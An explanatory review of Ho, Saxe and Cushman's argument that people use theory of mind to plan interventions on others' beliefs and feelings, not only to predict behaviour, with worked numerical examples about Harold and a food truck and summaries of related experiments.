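# Ho, Saxe and Cushman on planning with theory of mind

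## Theory of mind and the view that it serves prediction

Theory of mind is people's understanding that others see, believe, want and feel things, and act accordingly. Researchers have usually said that it serves to predict what others will do. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that people also use it to change what others think, feel and do, and that this use explains much of its structure.

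Mark Ho is an assistant professor of psychology at New York University. According to the Deep RL Course's profile, Ho builds computational theories of how goals and values shape people's decisions and social interactions. Rebecca Saxe is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at MIT. The Tech's *Science lab spotlight* (2019) introduced Saxe's lab with the example of someone who spoons powder from a pot labelled "deadly poison" into a companion's coffee, but the powder turns out to be sugar and the companion is unharmed. How much blame the first person deserves depends on what that person believed, and the lab studies how people's brains handle such questions. Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, studies moral judgment and decision-making. Ho and Cushman had already written together in 2021 about communicative demonstrations, which are actions people perform to show somebody something.

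### Harold and the food truck

*At the heart of human communication* (Bambini and Lecce, 2025) gives the common definition of theory of mind as the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Ho and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions and feelings. A causal model lets a person work out what would happen to one thing if someone deliberately changed another. Someone who could attribute beliefs to others but had no idea what those beliefs lead to would have theory of mind in the common sense but not in this narrower one.

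The review's running example concerns Harold, who usually orders lunch from a Lebanese food truck. This morning he saw the truck in the north lot. It has since moved to the south lot, which his friend Grace knows but Harold doesn't. The question is where Harold will go at lunchtime.

Grace can predict that Harold will go to the north lot and be disappointed when he gets there. She uses theory of mind to reach this prediction in steps. Harold saw the truck in the north lot and infers that it hasn't moved, so he believes it is still there. This belief and his desire for Lebanese food lead him to plan to walk north.

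Grace has just passed a version of the false belief task, which tests whether someone can say where another person will look for an object that was moved without that person's knowledge. Psychologists mostly give it to young children. In variants that Bambini and Lecce describe, the mistaken belief concerns a candy box that holds pencils, or a sponge that looks like a rock. The belief has to be false because, if Harold were right about the truck, Grace could predict where he would walk just by reporting where the truck is, and nobody could tell whether she had thought about his beliefs.

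### The case for prediction

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) paper about chimpanzees. They called the ability to infer mental states a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone with a system of inferences about them can use it to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas, which were out of reach in four different ways. After each tape, Sarah chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff interpreted her choices to mean that she took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them.

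Premack and Woodruff saw that Sarah may not have been predicting anything. She could have been choosing what the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see him do. They ran the problems again with two different men and added photographs of failures and mishaps, such as the man falling over the box. Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight for a man she showed no affection for, which looks more like preference than prediction. The same paper reports that when a trainer kept the food for himself, two of four young chimpanzees came to direct him to the wrong container, though Premack and Woodruff would not yet call this lying. The original evidence thus covered more than prediction, but they used prediction to explain the term "theory of mind".

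Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) reasoned in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* that a child who cannot work out what other people believe cannot predict what they will do, and that this might explain a crucial part of the social difficulty in autism. They used a puppet play that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had devised. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, a second doll moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed. Most of the typically developing children and most of the children with Down's syndrome passed, although the autistic group had a higher mental age.

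The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the view its most general form. To take what he called the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. The great attraction of this method is that it needs little information. We can predict Harold's lunch from what he wants and where he thinks it is, whereas nobody knows the state of his neurons or could predict his lunch from it if they did. The method also covers behaviour that no one has seen before, because a rational agent with a new belief will do something new.

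*The social brain?* (2007) argues that the function of the social brain is to let us predict what other people will do, and that the better we predict this, the more successful our dealings with them will be. Saxe also worked in this tradition. Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013), in *Theory of Mind*, took up predictive coding, the idea that neural signals carry the difference between what the brain expected and the input it received. They proposed extending this idea from the senses to inferences about other people's goals, thoughts and personalities.

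### Inverse planning

None of this explains how an observer gets from someone's movements to that person's beliefs. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, offered a method. Inverse planning means inferring a person's beliefs and desires by asking which ones would make their action a sensible plan. The observer begins with a model of planning that runs forwards: given certain beliefs and desires, and assuming that people act more or less rationally, how likely is each action? Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

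P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

On the right-hand side, the model of planning gives the probability of the actions. The other factor is how plausible that state of mind was before the person acted.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) applied the method to beliefs and desires together, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the person can see. Harold's food truck comes from this work. In one scenario, a campus has two parking spots and three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, that might use them. A hungry student walks past the Korean truck, goes far enough round a building to see the Lebanese truck in the other spot, then turns back and eats Korean. An observer would naturally conclude that he wanted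 Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck might be there, even though no Mexican truck ever appears.

Some invented numbers illustrate the calculation. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the student likes Korean or Mexican food best. A lover of Korean food would walk past the Korean truck perhaps one time in twenty. A lover of Mexican food who thinks the Mexican truck may be round the corner would do so perhaps three times in five. Multiplying each figure by one half gives 0.025 and 0.30, so after the walk the probability that the student likes Mexican food best is 0.30 / 0.325, or about 92 per cent. (A lover of Lebanese food might also have walked past, but wouldn't have turned back.) The observer can now run the planning model forwards to predict that tomorrow, with the Mexican truck in plain view, the student will go straight to it.

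This let researchers compare the results of Dennett's recipe, judgment by judgment, with what people infer. It also made a causal model central to the prediction view, since the calculation depends on how beliefs and desires cause actions. However, the observer in this set-up only watches and does not intervene.

### Predicting from what usually follows

People can also predict others with less effort. In *Seeing the Social Future*, Thornton describes someone who passes a colleague's office with a question in mind, sees a furrowed brow and tense shoulders over a laptop, and decides to wait. The colleague is busy, and busy people tend to react badly to interruptions, which office workers have many chances to learn from experience.

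Tamir and Thornton (2018), in *Modeling the Predictive Social Mind*, built a general account on this sort of knowledge. It has an observable layer, other people's actions, and two hidden layers, their mental states and their traits. A small set of psychological dimensions organises each layer, and people use closeness on these dimensions to predict what comes next. For example, peeling vegetables is closer to stirring a pot than to dancing, and someone who is peeling is more likely to stir a pot soon than to start dancing. Although the account includes mental states, Ho and colleagues class it with the statistical alternatives to theory of mind, because it links things that tend to occur together without representing what causes what.

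People have some knowledge of how likely one action is to follow another. Thornton and Tamir (2021), in *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, measured how often one action follows another in film scripts, Americans' diaries of their day, how-to instructions and annotated video. They then asked participants to rate the same transitions, such as how likely someone who is stretching is to run next. In the four studies where they could average the ratings for every pair of actions, the averages correlated with the measured frequencies at between 0.34 and 0.38, roughly 40 to 55 per cent of the highest correlation that the noise in the data allowed. Single participants did worse, with mean correlations between 0.13 and 0.20. Participants were also much better at judging which actions cluster together than at judging which comes first. When Thornton and Tamir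 isolated the order of events, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.20.

Some evidence from the brain also supports this view. *Neural representations of situations and mental states* (2024) cites work in which thinking about a mental state evoked a pattern of activity similar to the patterns for states that tend to follow it, such as regret after rage.

These results show that people know roughly which states and actions tend to follow others. They don't show that people rely on this knowledge alone, and Thornton and Tamir don't claim that they do. They list goals, intentions and emotions among the other cues that people use. A map of states and actions also does not easily represent what a person believes. It can place "believing" near "expecting", but Grace's prediction depends on Harold's belief that the truck is in the north lot.

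This discussion relies on a distinction between predictive and causal models. A **predictive model** captures which events go together or follow one another, without saying which cause which. For example, if you have noticed that your flatmate usually goes to bed soon after plugging in her phone, you can predict that she'll be asleep before long when you see it charging. A **causal model** also covers what would happen to one variable if somebody deliberately changed another. You know that plugging the phone in for her wouldn't make her go to bed, but that learning her train leaves at six tomorrow probably would. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a predictive model gives P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y when one *observes* that X is x, and a causal model gives P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when one *sets* X to x.

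### What Grace's right answer shows

Grace does not need a causal model to pass the false belief task. Ho and colleagues point out that she could have learned from watching Harold on other days that when he wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck. She can use this rule to predict that he will go to the north lot. The rule includes no belief about where the truck is now and no causal claim, so she could answer correctly whether or not she represented Harold's belief.

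Researchers who study apes have long worried that competent social behaviour may not require a theory of mind. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk suggested that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already form abstractions about behaviour, and that humans later added a second system that represents the same behaviour in terms of minds. If so, the older system could produce much of this social behaviour.

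The rule that Harold goes where he last saw the truck can fail. Suppose he last saw it in the north lot, but a colleague emails him at eleven to say that it has moved south. The rule predicts that he will go to the north lot, while anyone who tracks his beliefs will expect him in the south lot. But Grace may also have watched Harold respond to emails, and so have a rule for them. With enough experience, a predictive model can account for almost any familiar exception, but it fails in situations unlike any she has observed. In the review's examples, Harold reaches the north lot and finds a gorilla or his grandmother there, and no record of his past lunches helps Grace guess what he does next.

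Premack and Woodruff had made a similar distinction. They wrote that expectations rest on associations in highly familiar situations and come from theories in novel ones. But most people's days are not very novel, and neither are most laboratory tasks. Ho and colleagues still list it as an open question how to tell whether someone who predicts correctly has used theory of mind or a well-trained predictive model. If theory of mind is for prediction, but a less demanding process does most of the predicting, it is unclear why people would need theory of mind at all.

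### Habit and planning

So far, Grace has only predicted what Harold will do. People also have to decide how to act towards one another, and as with prediction, they can use a method that takes little computation or one that takes a lot.

The method that takes less computation is **habit**, which means choosing an action because it has brought a reward before, without forecasting its effects. A man whose jokes have gone down well at the start of meetings may open every meeting with one, even a meeting about redundancies. Because he isn't forecasting how people will react, he may joke even when the usual reaction is no longer likely or no longer what he wants.

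**Planning** is choosing an action by simulating the effects of several and comparing their expected values. An action's expected value is the worth of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a woman has bad news for her brother, who has an exam tomorrow. She imagines that if she tells him tonight, he will lie awake, and that if she tells him tomorrow evening, he may resent the delay but will have slept. She judges the resentment to be the lesser harm, so she waits. She has chosen between two **interventions**, which are actions taken to change a variable. Here the variable is what her brother believes, which in turn affects how he feels.

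## The argument that theory of mind serves planning

Ho and colleagues argue that people need a causal model of other minds to influence one another in new ways, because they have to know what would follow from each action open to them. For example, a woman who puts off giving her brother bad news has to forecast how telling him would affect him. Ho and colleagues compare the traditional view, that theory of mind is for predicting behavior, to treating a theory of cooking as a way of guessing what will come out of the kitchen. Later researchers, including Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, call the use of a causal model to plan interventions on another mind **planning theory of mind**.

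### The south door and the south window

Grace now wants Harold to get his Lebanese lunch, so she needs him to go to the south lot. Their building has a north door and a south door, and Harold uses the south door only when he is heading for the truck in the south lot.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Grace has watched Harold leave for lunch on 100 days. On 40 of them he believed the truck was in the south lot, left by the south door and went to the south lot. On the other 60 he believed it was in the north lot, left by the north door and went north. Every time he used the south door he ended up in the south lot:

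P(south lot | south door) = 40/40 = 1

Grace could hardly ask for a better predictor. But if she urges Harold to use the south door today, he will walk out of it, turn round and head north, because he still believes the truck is there. If she had pushed him through the south door on all 100 days, he would have reached the south lot only on the 40 days when he was going there anyway:

P(south lot | do(south door)) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

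He goes there exactly as often without her help. The door Harold chooses predicts his destination because one belief causes both, and pushing him through the door does not change that belief.

Grace can't repair her predictive model by adding what Harold saw each morning. The case she faces, in which he sees the truck in the north lot and then leaves by the south door, never occurred in the 100 days she recorded.

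The trap is not specific to reasoning about minds. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize. A program learns from the expert's record and then picks a box without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own pick as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it will be certain of winning when its real chance is one half.

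Grace should ask Harold to look out of the south window, from which he can see the truck. Suppose he spots it 95 times in 100. Then P(south lot | do(look out of the window)) is 0.95, even on a day when he starts out believing that the truck is in the north lot. Harold may rarely look out of that window before lunch, in which case the window would be useless for predicting where he goes. Grace finds this intervention by working out which belief makes him go north and what would change it.

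### The white lie

In the review's second example, Grace has to get Harold to the truck without letting their officemate Luke find out where it is. She tells Harold, while Luke can hear, that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he walks over and sees the truck.

The table compares this lie with three other things Grace could do. The numbers are again invented. Grace gains 10 points if Harold finds the truck, loses 10 if Luke finds out, and loses 1 if she tells a lie.

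| Action | Chance that Harold finds the truck | Chance that Luke finds out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Harold the truth aloud | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9.5 − 9.0 = 0.5 |
| Urge Harold to use the south door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass Harold a note | 0.90 | 0.40 | 9.0 − 4.0 = 5.0 |
| Mention free T-shirts | 0.75 | 0.05 | 7.5 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 6.0 |

Lying is Grace's best option, although it is less likely than telling the truth to get Harold to his lunch. If Luke leaves for a meeting, telling the truth is worth 9.5 points, and Grace should do that. If lying loses her more than 2 points, she should pass the note. She can work this out without trying any of it on Harold, because her model represents what an action would do separately from how much she wants the result.

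She would probably never have thought of the T-shirts just by watching people, since nobody normally learns where a food truck is by hearing about free clothes. People tend to believe colleagues, go and get what they want, and notice a truck when they are standing next to it. Each of these steps is ordinary, and only the combination is new. Planners need new combinations more than forecasters do, because people usually plan in order to bring about something that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

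### One model for several problems

Ho and colleagues describe predictive models and habits as siloed, meaning that each suits one problem and is no use for the other. Grace can use a predictive model to work out that Harold will go north, but not to decide what to do about it. She may habitually use a turn of phrase because Harold smiles at it, but that habit doesn't help her predict where he will have lunch. With a causal model, she can both predict what he will do and choose how to influence him.

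People also use the same model to make moral judgments. When Harold finds there are no T-shirts, how much he blames Grace will depend on whether he thinks she meant to help him or to make a fool of him. Here too, people can judge with less effort, such as by applying fixed rules. But someone who knows only that speeding is forbidden can't tell when a driver will speed anyway, or how to stop them.

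The drawback of planning is the amount of computation it requires. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that a person with K options at each of N steps faces K^N possible sequences. For example, someone with twenty things to say at each of three points in a conversation faces 8,000 sequences.

Ho and colleagues therefore concede that habit plausibly drives a large share of everyday influence. Many such habits start as plans. If Grace had to direct Harold to the truck every day, she would soon do it without working out how. Ho and colleagues expect people to plan mainly when they have a new goal or face a new constraint, and suggest that these occasions are likely to be memorable and consequential. This makes the claim much narrower than the title "Planning with Theory of Mind" might suggest, since most everyday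 influence could happen without planning.

Experiments on nonsocial decisions also find that people mix habit and planning. In the two-step task, a participant's first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, and a second choice from that pair may win money. After a win that follows a rare transition, a participant acting from habit would tend to repeat the first choice, because a reward followed it. A planner would tend to switch, because the other first choice leads to the winning pair more reliably. But Kuperwajs and colleagues report that researchers now dispute how to interpret the results, because sophisticated habit learning can produce choices that look planned, and people who plan with a mistaken understanding of the task can seem to act from habit. Habit and planning will be even harder to tell apart in a conversation than in a game with two choices,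 and Ho and colleagues list this problem among their open questions.

People may also combine planning and habit within a single decision. In one scheme that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, a person simulates the first few steps and relies on habitual values for the rest. Grace might plan how to mention the T-shirts but rely on habit for the small talk that follows.

### What planning demands of the model

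Grace can predict where Harold will go by starting from what she knows and running her model forwards. Choosing what to say to him requires her to run it for many possible remarks, most of which achieve nothing, and remember the promising ones while she compares them. Ho and colleagues argue that a model must have a certain form to be usable for this kind of choice.

A theory of mind that serves planning has to be abstract. "Harold wants Lebanese food" leaves out how much he wants it, which dish he has in mind and why. Omitting these details lets a planner group together all the actions that would have the same effect. Telling Harold that the food is poisoned and filling him up with pizza are very different actions, but either would remove the desire and so change where he goes. Ho and colleagues draw on AI systems that play video games, where overly detailed models of the game made it infeasible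 to plan more than a few steps ahead. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, instead learns a model that keeps only what matters for simulating good moves.

The model also has to be made of separate parts, such as Harold's belief and his desire, so that Grace can change one without changing the other. She can also replace a distant goal, a happy Harold, with a nearer one, a Harold who knows where the truck is. The parts can also contain one another. If Harold can guess that Grace is hinting at something, she can be vaguer in front of Luke, but then she has to represent what Harold thinks she wants him to believe.

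Even so, nobody can plan with everything they know about two colleagues. **Value-guided construal** is the process of building a simplified causal model for the goal at hand, one that contains only the causes and effects worth thinking about. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, define the value of such a simplified model, c, as

value(c) = U(plan made with c) − C(c)

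where U is how well the plan works in the real world, with all its complications, and C is the number of causal relationships in the model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to driving: a driver who thinks only about the car being overtaken may plan a manoeuvre that ends in a collision with another car in the passing lane.

Using the values in the table, suppose each relationship Grace considers subtracts half a point from the worth of her model. If she considers only how Harold's belief affects where he walks, she will tell him the truth aloud. This plan seems excellent to her, but it is really worth only 0.5 because Luke hears her, so the model is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If she adds that Luke can overhear, she will pass the note, and the model is worth 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0. If she also adds who would want a T-shirt, she will find the white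 lie, and the model is worth 6.0 − 1.5 = 4.5. If each relationship subtracted more than one point, she would do better to leave out who would want a T-shirt.

Ho, Abel and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. In their first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that an ideal planner would have included. In another experiment, participants chose which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just finished, and the theory predicted both how often they were right and how confident they felt. These predictions held after the researchers controlled for the answers of other people who had looked at the same mazes without planning, or had followed a trail of crumbs through them.

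This is good evidence that people simplify a problem in order to plan. However, the obstacles were walls, not people. Ho, Abel and colleagues also leave open how people find a good simplification. They computed their predictions by trying every possible subset of obstacles, but they don't suggest that people do this.

Finally, a planner needs a way to think of good options and discard bad ones. Grace could email Harold, show him a photograph, pay him to walk south, or put the truck on the evening news. Ho and colleagues suggest that people first recall actions that have often been useful, or that they have worked out before, and then discard those that break the current constraints. Once Grace sees that Luke mustn't know, she should rule out telling the truth aloud rather than look for better ways to phrase it.

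These demands don't all support Ho, Saxe and Cushman's case equally. Inverse planning already treated beliefs and desires as abstract parts that combine, even though its observer only watched, so a researcher interested only in prediction could have arrived at the same structure. The demand about recall is more distinctive of planning, because a planner should think first of what would be useful, whereas someone who uses theory of mind only to predict should think first of what is likely. The review also leaves open how the mind prioritizes the mental states that are easiest to influence.

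### Does planning require beliefs and desires?

So far the argument shows that a planner has to know what actions do, but it doesn't follow that the planner has to represent beliefs and desires.

Suppose Grace has spent a year trying things out on Harold. She has urged him through doors, sent him emails and pointed out of windows. Each time she has noted the situation, what she did and where he went, but nothing about what he believed. Today she can look for the action that has worked best in similar situations. This is more than a habit, because she can use her notes to predict where he will go, and tomorrow she could use the same notes to send him north.

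Ortega and colleagues explain why notes like these can be used to estimate what an action causes. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers treat the system's own action as a setting that selects which probabilities apply, rather than as one more event to explain. The action is then no evidence about hidden facts, and its observed results give an estimate of P(Y | do(X)). This works for Grace as long as nothing missing from her notes affected both her choice and Harold's. If she urged him through the south door only on days when he had just told her that the truck was there, and she didn't write that down, she would draw the wrong conclusion from her notes, as she did from the door.

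As long as that condition holds, Grace's notes are a causal model but not a theory of mind. The comparison between predictive models, habits and theory of mind therefore leaves out a fourth possibility, a model of what one's own actions do that contains no mental states. MuZero, which Ho and colleagues present as a successful planner, uses roughly this kind of model. It learns what follows from its moves, and its designers gave it no variables for what an opponent believes.

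Some recent theorems help locate the gap. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that does well at enough multi-step goals must have learned the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Their proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, an agent that will take the same action 100 times might have to choose at the start between the goal of getting a certain result at most k times and the goal of getting it more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. If the action produces the result 30 per cent of the time, the agent's choice will change when k is around 30, which reveals the probability. Agents that care only about the next state do not need this knowledge.

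This supports the first half of the argument, that flexible planning requires knowledge of effects. But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, and other people's beliefs are hidden. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, for goals that refer to the hidden states, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world when its goals concern only what it can observe.

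The distinction applies to Grace, at least loosely. Getting Harold to the south lot is an observable goal, and in principle she could achieve it from her notes. Keeping Luke ignorant and making Harold happy are goals about what Luke believes and what Harold feels. People care a great deal about such mental states for their own sake, which gives a planner a reason to represent them that a goal about a food truck's location doesn't provide.

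The best reply available to Ho and colleagues is that people successfully influence one another in situations for which they have no notes. Suppose Grace knows ten ways to change what Harold believes about the truck, and ten things that depend on that belief, such as where he walks, what he tells Luke and whether he takes an umbrella. If she learned the link between each action and each result separately, she would need to learn 100 links. If she represents the belief, she needs only 20, ten from actions to the belief and ten from the belief to results. When Harold installs an app that tracks food trucks, she has an eleventh way to change his belief and immediately knows all ten consequences. The notes are also inadequate once Luke matters, because Grace can't learn from a year of experiments on Harold whether Luke likes T-shirts.

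This reply has some mathematical support. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent must learn a causal model to keep performing well when its environment changes in many different ways. Richens and colleagues add that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Neither result shows that the model must describe minds in terms of beliefs and desires.

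A sceptic can still ask whether the intervening variable has to be mental. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, raises this question about chimpanzees, which prefer to steal food through an opaque tunnel and through a quiet trapdoor. An animal that understood noticing could connect the two methods, but Andrews argues that an animal that thought only in terms of detection, in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid, could connect them too. Novel situations don't settle the question either. If a chimpanzee that has worn opaque goggles then steals from someone else wearing them, it may understand that the wearer can't see, or it may only have learned that whoever wears those goggles can't do things.

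For Harold, though, Grace needs more than detection. She needs a variable that sight, email and hearsay can all change, that can be wrong about where the truck is, and that has different effects depending on what Harold wants. Such a variable functions as a belief, even if a sceptic calls it something else. Andrews reports that even Penn and Povinelli, in a 2007 paper on chimpanzees, accepted that evidence of an intervening variable that groups different behaviours by their common cause would be enough.

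An engineering experiment illustrates one use of such variables. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. They trained a neural network to infer each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, and to predict the destination from these and the path so far. A second network had the same training but could bypass the inferred preferences and beliefs when predicting, and it was about as accurate. With the first network, however, the researchers could edit the inferred beliefs directly to explore what would happen if a pedestrian thought differently. When they changed a pedestrian's beliefs so that a place was marked as closed, the predicted chance of a visit fell, though in a complex way. Because the researchers had built beliefs into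 both the simulated pedestrians and the training, the experiment leaves open whether a planner would come to represent beliefs without being taught to.

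## Evidence on how people influence one another

If people use the same causal model to predict others and to influence them, a computer model built only to match their predictions should also match the interventions they choose. *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind* (Chen, Houlihan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a television game show. Saxe co-wrote the paper, which is the fullest direct test of the review's claim.

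### Choosing what a player will feel

At the end of the British show *Golden Balls*, two players secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) reports that observers expect a player to feel joy, relief and gratitude when both have split, and disappointment, envy and contempt when the other player has stolen.

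Houlihan and colleagues built a model of how observers reach these expectations. It first uses inverse planning to infer from a player's choice what the player believed about the opponent and how much the player cared about money, fairness and reputation. It then compares the outcome with those beliefs and desires, for example by checking whether the player won less than expected. Finally, it converts these comparisons, which psychologists call appraisals, into strengths for 20 emotions, using a formula that the researchers fitted to people's ratings. The model describes what observers think players feel, which may differ from what players actually feel.

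Chen and colleagues took over this emotion model without retraining it. For each intervention I that a participant could make, they ran the model to find the expected strength of the emotion the participant was trying to cause. They then assumed that people choose interventions with probability

p(I) ∝ exp(β · E[emotion | I])

where β sets how strongly people favour the most effective intervention. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that both players stole, and a participant has to make one of them feel guiltier. The model puts that player's guilt at 0.3 if nothing changes, at 0.1 if the player had split, and at 0.6 if the opponent had split. With β at 10, the participant will change the opponent's choice about 95 per cent of the time. With β at 2, the figure is only 52 per cent.

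For the first experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 300 people online and discarded the fastest tenth. Participants saw how a round had ended and had to make one player feel more of a given emotion. They could change that player's choice, the opponent's choice, or neither. The model's probabilities correlated with participants' choices at 0.86 across the 20 emotions and four possible endings. The correlation was 0.46 for a version of the model that included only money, without fairness or reputation, and 0.12 for a baseline that left out the emotion and used only how often people pick each option.

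In the second experiment, 250 recruits designed a round from scratch. They chose what both players did, whether the jackpot was around $100 or more than $60,000, and whether the game took place on live television or anonymously over the radio. Chen and colleagues kept the value of β from the first experiment, so they had nothing left to adjust. For the players' actions, the model's correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.16 for the money-only version and 0.40 for the baseline. Chen and colleagues did not model the choice between television and radio.

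The model was worse at predicting the size of the jackpot participants chose. Participants almost always made it large, but for some emotions the model gave large and small jackpots similar probabilities, because the amount barely changed the strength of the emotion. Chen and colleagues don't know whether such mismatches come from the emotion model or from the choice rule. Under that rule, a slightly better option is only slightly more likely to be chosen, whereas a participant who always picked the better option would choose the large jackpot every time. Participants may also have used a rule of thumb, such as that more money makes any feeling stronger, instead of simulating the jackpot's effect.

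Chen and colleagues also admit that a less structured predictor, without beliefs, desires or appraisals, could in theory give the same results. Grace's notes on Harold showed the same gap. The researchers suggest asking people to intervene in situations unlike those the model was trained on, or to change a player's beliefs or desires directly.

The experiment also raises the same problem as Harold's south door. In the emotion model, a player's decision to split is evidence that the player cares about fairness, which affects the emotions the model predicts. That makes sense if the player chose to split, but if a participant makes the player split, the action is no longer evidence of the player's motives. Chen and colleagues ran the model the same way in both cases. Participants may have imagined a player who freely chose to split, which would make the calculation right. But then they were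 only picking the kind of round that goes with a given emotion, and a predictive model could do that too.

### Doing a task and showing it

Demonstrations are closer to everyday influence, because a demonstrator controls only her own actions. Someone who cooks a chicken for dinner washes her hands and gets on with it, but someone who is teaching a beginner makes sure that the beginner sees her do it. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), modelled this difference. Their demonstrator assumes that the learner will interpret what she does by inverse planning, as if she were simply doing the task, and she prefers actions from which the learner will draw the right conclusion:

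P(demonstration | fact) ∝ P(learner infers the fact | demonstration)^α

Here α sets how strongly she favours the most informative demonstration. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that she wants to show that orange tiles are safe to walk on. Someone simply crossing the floor steps on orange half the time if it is safe and one time in ten if it is dangerous. A learner who initially thinks the two equally likely will be 83 per cent sure that orange is safe after seeing her step on it, and 36 per cent sure after seeing her avoid it. With α at 1, she should step on orange 70 per cent of the time (0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36)), compared with 50 per cent if nobody were watching.

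In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three marked squares. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct square, while others earned one based on how well a partner who watched their moves would do. To reach the upper-right square, a person could go right and then up, but going up first is clearer because going right first looks like heading for the lower-right square. On two of the goals, people whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. They did this even though their partner would see which square they ended up on. They also swerved more on the way to the lower-right square, which the model had not predicted.

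A second task used coloured tiles. Orange, purple and blue were each either safe or lost the player two points, and all 58 participants knew which were which. Those who were showing a partner also knew that the partner would watch their route without seeing the points, and would then have to cross a different grid. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing wandered over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

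Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, developed this into a model of a demonstrator who plans how each move will change both her position on the grid and the learner's beliefs, and who values both. Adding the learner's beliefs greatly improved the model's fit to people who were showing the coloured tiles, but made no significant difference for people who were just doing the task. The odds that a new participant would judge a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high after watching someone who was showing as after watching someone who was just doing the task.

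Their most informative experiment used green "jumper" tiles, which could carry a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times out of four and weak ones once out of four. Players lost ten points for landing on a red tile. The 41 people in the showing group had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak. If the partner learns only by counting how often the jumpers work, the demonstrator should jump a lot but has no reason to risk landing on red. If the partner also thinks about what the demonstrator is trying to do, an attempt to leap over a red tile is informative even when it fails, because nobody would try it with a weak jumper. The showing group jumped more than people who were just doing the task, and a larger share of their jumps were risky.

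This is better evidence for planning with theory of mind than the game-show results, because the risky jumps make sense only if the learner infers intentions. A general habit of exaggerating when teaching might explain the extra jumping, but it less easily explains why people exposed themselves to the red tiles. But the evidence is more about what people choose than how they choose it. Ho and colleagues say their theory describes the problem people solve without committing to how they solve it, so people could be reaching similar choices by shortcuts.

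Speakers often have to influence beliefs and feelings at once. In an example from the review by Ho and colleagues, Harold asks Grace whether she likes Lebanese food, which she doesn't. "Excellent" would mislead him and "terrible" might hurt him, so she says "not bad". Models that plan remarks by considering what a listener will infer reproduce such choices, and related models capture how people balance learning something against looking competent. People are also worse at managing the impression they make when they have to think about something else, as one would expect if it takes planning. But the models cover only a few possible remarks and goals, and people practise being polite so often that much of their politeness may be habit.

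### Evidence from the brain

Ho and colleagues also cite brain imaging. The temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, are especially active when people read stories or watch films that require them to understand the characters' minds. Activity there is particularly high when people need to consider someone's beliefs or desires to predict something unusual, and when they excuse someone who did harm by accident because of a false belief. Magnetic pulses that disrupt the right temporo-parietal junction make people rely less on mental states in their moral judgments.

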